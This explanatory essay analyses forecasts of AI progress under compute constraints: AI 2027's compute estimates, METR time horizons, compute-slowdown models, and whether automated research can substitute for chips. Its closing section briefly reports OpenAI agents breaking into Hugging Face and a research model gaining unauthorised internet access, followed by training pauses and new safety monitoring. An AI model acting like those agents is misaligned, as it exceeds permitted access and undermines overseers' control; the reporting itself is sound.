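*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the computing power behind the scenario. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027.

| | Dean's forecast | Later figures |
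|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | On course for about 50 million |
| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Leading company's computing bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's computing bill, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
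| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $81 billion a year by October (Anthropic) |

Dean's forecasts for chips and spending were close for 2025 and too low for 2026. The power forecast for 2025 was half the later estimate. The world's stock of AI chips only has to double in 2027 to reach the 100 million H100e that Dean predicted for the end of that year.

The scenario's predictions about AI's abilities have been less accurate. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original forecast had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months. A recent estimate for the most powerful available models is 30 to 40 hours. AI fell behind the scenario's schedule even though the world got slightly more computing power than the scenario assumed. Even so, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects AI progress to accelerate sharply in 2027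 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Dean expects growth in computing power to slow after 2027. Until then, AI chip makers can take a growing share of TSMC's advanced wafers. Once few are left to take, Dean expects growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. If chips keep improving 1.35-fold a year, annual sales of computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

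### A model of the delay

To estimate how long slower compute growth would delay AI progress, forecasters need a measure of that progress. Many use the time horizon, devised by the research nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert takes. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

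Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the time horizon to computing power with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A measures how much good methods multiply the effect of C. In the second equation, which describes how methods improve, E is the computing power used for experiments, λ sets how much the experiments help, and a positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Developers therefore have to keep increasing E to improve methods at a steady rate.

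Time horizons and research computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Slower growth in computing power slows progress both because final training runs grow more slowly and because researchers can run fewer experiments to find better methods.

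Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how far each model's balance of size and training text was from the most efficient one. With ten times the training compute, the time horizon was about 2.8 times as long.

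The line flattened slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample. The test also doesn't check the second equation, which rests on the boldest assumption, that experiments rather than researchers limit the search for better methods. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI systems could replace those researchers and make progress without more chips, the model would no longer apply.

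For their forecast they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model then gives these delays:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress needed to reach them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test is real, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

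The model also assumes that progress responds immediately to computing power. Another commenter on Nesov's essay expected a slowdown in compute growth in 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use larger clusters.

### Time horizons in 2026

AI has advanced much faster than the model's starting trend. If time horizons doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, they would reach a 40-hour work week around January 2028, or about 2030 with the slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has already reached about a week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These results come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

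At that pace, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay would then apply to longer tasks instead.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, also described a possible slowdown, back to seven-month doublings by the end of the year, but the November figures show no sign of it.

The new pace is hard to reconcile with progress being strictly proportional to compute growth. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold. For the model to match the faster pace, research computing would also have to grow about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025. Moving chips from customers to research could explain part of the difference, but better training for reasoning and help from AI itself probably contributed too. Compute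 growth still matters, but the model probably overstates how closely progress follows it.

METR's time-horizon measurements are rough. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Understanding AI). METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks because the newest models failed few of those tasks (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer ones.

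Some increases in AI time horizons are also harder to achieve than others of the same multiple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the growth rate in the easier range a poor guide to later growth, but it can't explain the latest gains, which all came above 30 minutes.

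Performance on real work is much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

OpenAI's figures still show fast growth. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. If that pace continues, they will complete half of OpenAI's week-long tasks around early 2029 and half of its month-long ones in 2030. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would delay both, and could hold back AI's usefulness in real research by years, even if AI had already reached the same milestones on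 benchmarks.

### Moonshot and the loss of overseas chips

Chinese developers may soon show what happens when a company loses computing power outright. Many of them rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

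The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's progress would slow by half or more.

This is only a company's expectation, and Chinese developers who want to keep their access to computing power have a reason to emphasise the harm. Moonshot could also release models less often but improve each one more. A sudden cut in compute would probably hurt more than slower growth, because the company would have to drop experiments and move its work to weaker chips at the same time.

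### When orbit could change the forecasts

Data centres in orbit are unlikely to affect any of these dates before the early 2030s. Forethought's slower timetable has only about 4 gigawatts launched in 2031, and the FCC's deadline for SpaceX's first 15 gigawatts or so is November 2035.

If AI data centres on the ground had 100 gigawatts by 2031, another 4 gigawatts in orbit would raise the total by 4%. With computing power growing 1.5-fold a year, each later level of computing power would then arrive about five weeks sooner. Fifteen gigawatts in orbit would make it arrive about four months sooner, but the total on the ground will probably be well above 100 gigawatts by 2035, which would shrink the effect.

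Even these gains require chips that would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity. If memory or wafers limit compute growth instead, the forecasts do not change.

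## Could better algorithms or automated research make up for scarce compute?

Better methods can make up for part of a slowdown in the growth of computing power, and AI systems have begun to find some of them. Whether they could make up for most of it depends on how much progress automated researchers can make without running experiments, which require chips.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computing power. Suppose a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year. Together, these improve its models as much as a 12-fold annual increase in computing power would. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, methods would have to become eight times as efficient each year to keep up that pace. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.9 times as fast as before, and researchers would have to achieve it while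 their supply of chips for experiments grew more slowly.

### Measuring progress in methods

The simplest measure of algorithmic progress is how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. For newer abilities, researchers usually measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part that extra computing power explains and credit the rest to better methods. That remainder also includes the effect of anything they fail to measure, such as better training data.

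Cunningham and colleagues collected the training estimates below. The last row comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× |
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5× |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5× |
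| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× |
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× |

One estimate for all stages of training implies a 43-fold gain over three years, and the other implies a thousandfold gain. Developers have disclosed little about the computing power behind their models since 2024, so outsiders cannot determine which estimate is more accurate.

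The gap between small and frontier scale matters more for the question of scarcity. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual innovations and found that most gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together, these gains were less than tenfold, or about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. The largest gains came from two changes that help big models more than small ones. Developers replaced LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

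Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows as well. If AI progress worked this way, better methods could not replace computing power for long. The real dependence on compute may be weaker, because the observed pattern partly reflects what researchers were looking for. Frontier developers had good reason to look for methods that improve their largest models, and a long chip shortage would give them a reason to look for methods that work with less compute.

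### Researchers and experiments

Optimists expect AI agents to take over AI research. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more agents, which would look for further gains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

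Sceptics reply that testing an idea still requires training a model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as arguing that if research needs both insight and experiments, a software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power ran short.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to describe this disagreement. It is close to zero for taxis and taxi drivers, since a second driver is little use without a second taxi, and very high for two brands of petrol.

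In this invented example, a laboratory starts with one unit of research labour and one unit of computing power, which are equally important. AI then multiplies the labour while the chips stay the same. The table gives the laboratory's research output compared with the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
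| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, output has a ceiling that no number of automated researchers can lift. At 1 or above, it has none.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy much more computing per employee if it can easily swap one for the other, but will hardly change its mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

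The first calculation gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes. The second replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its frontier model. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers could not make up for a shortage of experiments.

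Both calculations start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. The first uses the price of each operation, which was falling. Companies spent more on computing as it got cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing something else. The second uses the price of an experiment of frontier size, which rose because frontier models grew so fast. If training runs grow 4.8-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much arithmetic each year, that price rises about 3.4-fold a year, far faster than wages. By this measure, companies spent more on computing as its price went up, which suggests that they could not do without it.

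Whether automated research could make up for scarce compute depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, a laboratory with many capable AI agents and few chips could still make progress. But there is evidence that the biggest past innovations helped mainly at large scale, which suggests that scarce compute would still hold research back.

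The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

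One reply to the sceptics is that a low elasticity also limits how much extra computing power can help. With an elasticity of 0.5 in the table above, unlimited chips could at most double the output of a fixed staff. A reader commenting on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* notes that computing power for AI experiments has varied about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be the scarce one, and automating it would help a great deal. This is a good argument against the simple version of the bottleneck, but not against the version in which experiments have to grow along with frontier models, because by that measure experiments have not become abundant.

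In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) considered an intermediate case, where the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is exactly 1 and computing power has two-thirds of the weight. Doubling research labour would then raise research output by only 26%. This cuts the estimated returns to automated research to about a third, below the level at which progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

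### Estimates from 2026

Tadepalli finds two conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating with no new chips or staff. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will hold back everything else. The compute needed to run AI also has to fall quickly enough, or the same chips will be spread over more and more tasks. Each condition requires a return above 1, and Tadepalli calculates returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency return means that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when it has to become at least twice as efficient to sustain the next doubling.

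When Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability, and the figure is probably too favourable because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The model is more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency gains is worth measuring. Both conditions never held in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but they held in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

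Cunningham and colleagues used a different test, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is

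4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A doubling over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve.

Making up for scarce chips is easier than sustaining an acceleration without any new chips. In the example at the start of this section, research on methods had to be about 1.9 times as fast to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold. By Anthropic's own account, AI had not yet sped up research that much by August.

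### What the agents do, and what they use

Automation inside the companies is nevertheless moving quickly. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had Anthropic's models rate how far Claude had taken over each. They estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. The estimate counts only staff time, so it doesn't include time spent waiting for chips.

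There is some evidence that AI could help researchers choose better experiments, which would save computing power. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to try next with its researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

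OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports direct savings from work done by its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The model rewrote many of the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%, so the same chips could serve about 25% more. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model that speeds up its output, which improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. A year earlier, the best-known example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that cut training time by 1%.

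Such gains are real but limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel already running at 50% of the possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Kernel speedups are also easy to check, while judging a new model design may take a large training run. They therefore expect spurts of progress in the parts of AI development that agents do well, followed by slower periods when the other parts hold back progress.

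The agents also need chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The company doesn't give the share, but it must have started at 1% or less. A chip can't run an experiment while it is running an agent, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more agents and testing more of their ideas. OpenAI adds that heavier use of agents does not by itself measure research progress.

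Automated research would let developers do more with the chips they have, but it would also make each additional chip more valuable. In Anthropic's scenario of complete self-improvement, computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A company with twice the chips could then run twice as many automated researchers and experiments.

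### People, safety rules and law

Faster AI research might not bring equally fast change outside the laboratories. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

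A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, fits this view. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. More chips would do little for a firm that has not worked out how to use AI. But demand from other customers kept computing power scarce in 2026.

Safety rules can stop research even when chips are available. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run. It also introduced monitoring that increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A fixed number of chips can therefore do about 17% less of that work. Under the new rules, staff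 must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI went further in a second pause, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). For those eleven days, safety was the binding constraint on that work, so more chips would not have advanced it. The direct effect was small, since computing power that grows fourfold a year grows only about 4% in eleven days. The reviews that OpenAI now requires before staff can use a research model, and again before release, may have a more lasting effect. If automated research shortened the time between new models to a few weeks, reviews of fixed length would take up a larger share of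 it.

Governments could also impose limits. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Cunningham and colleagues think political barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if it were technically possible. They cite the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, which followed an earlier hands-off approach. Tadepalli suggests that a government could target efficiency, because on the central estimate, reducing the return to efficiency by 6% would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. To enforce such a limit, regulators would need to know how fast each company's efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.
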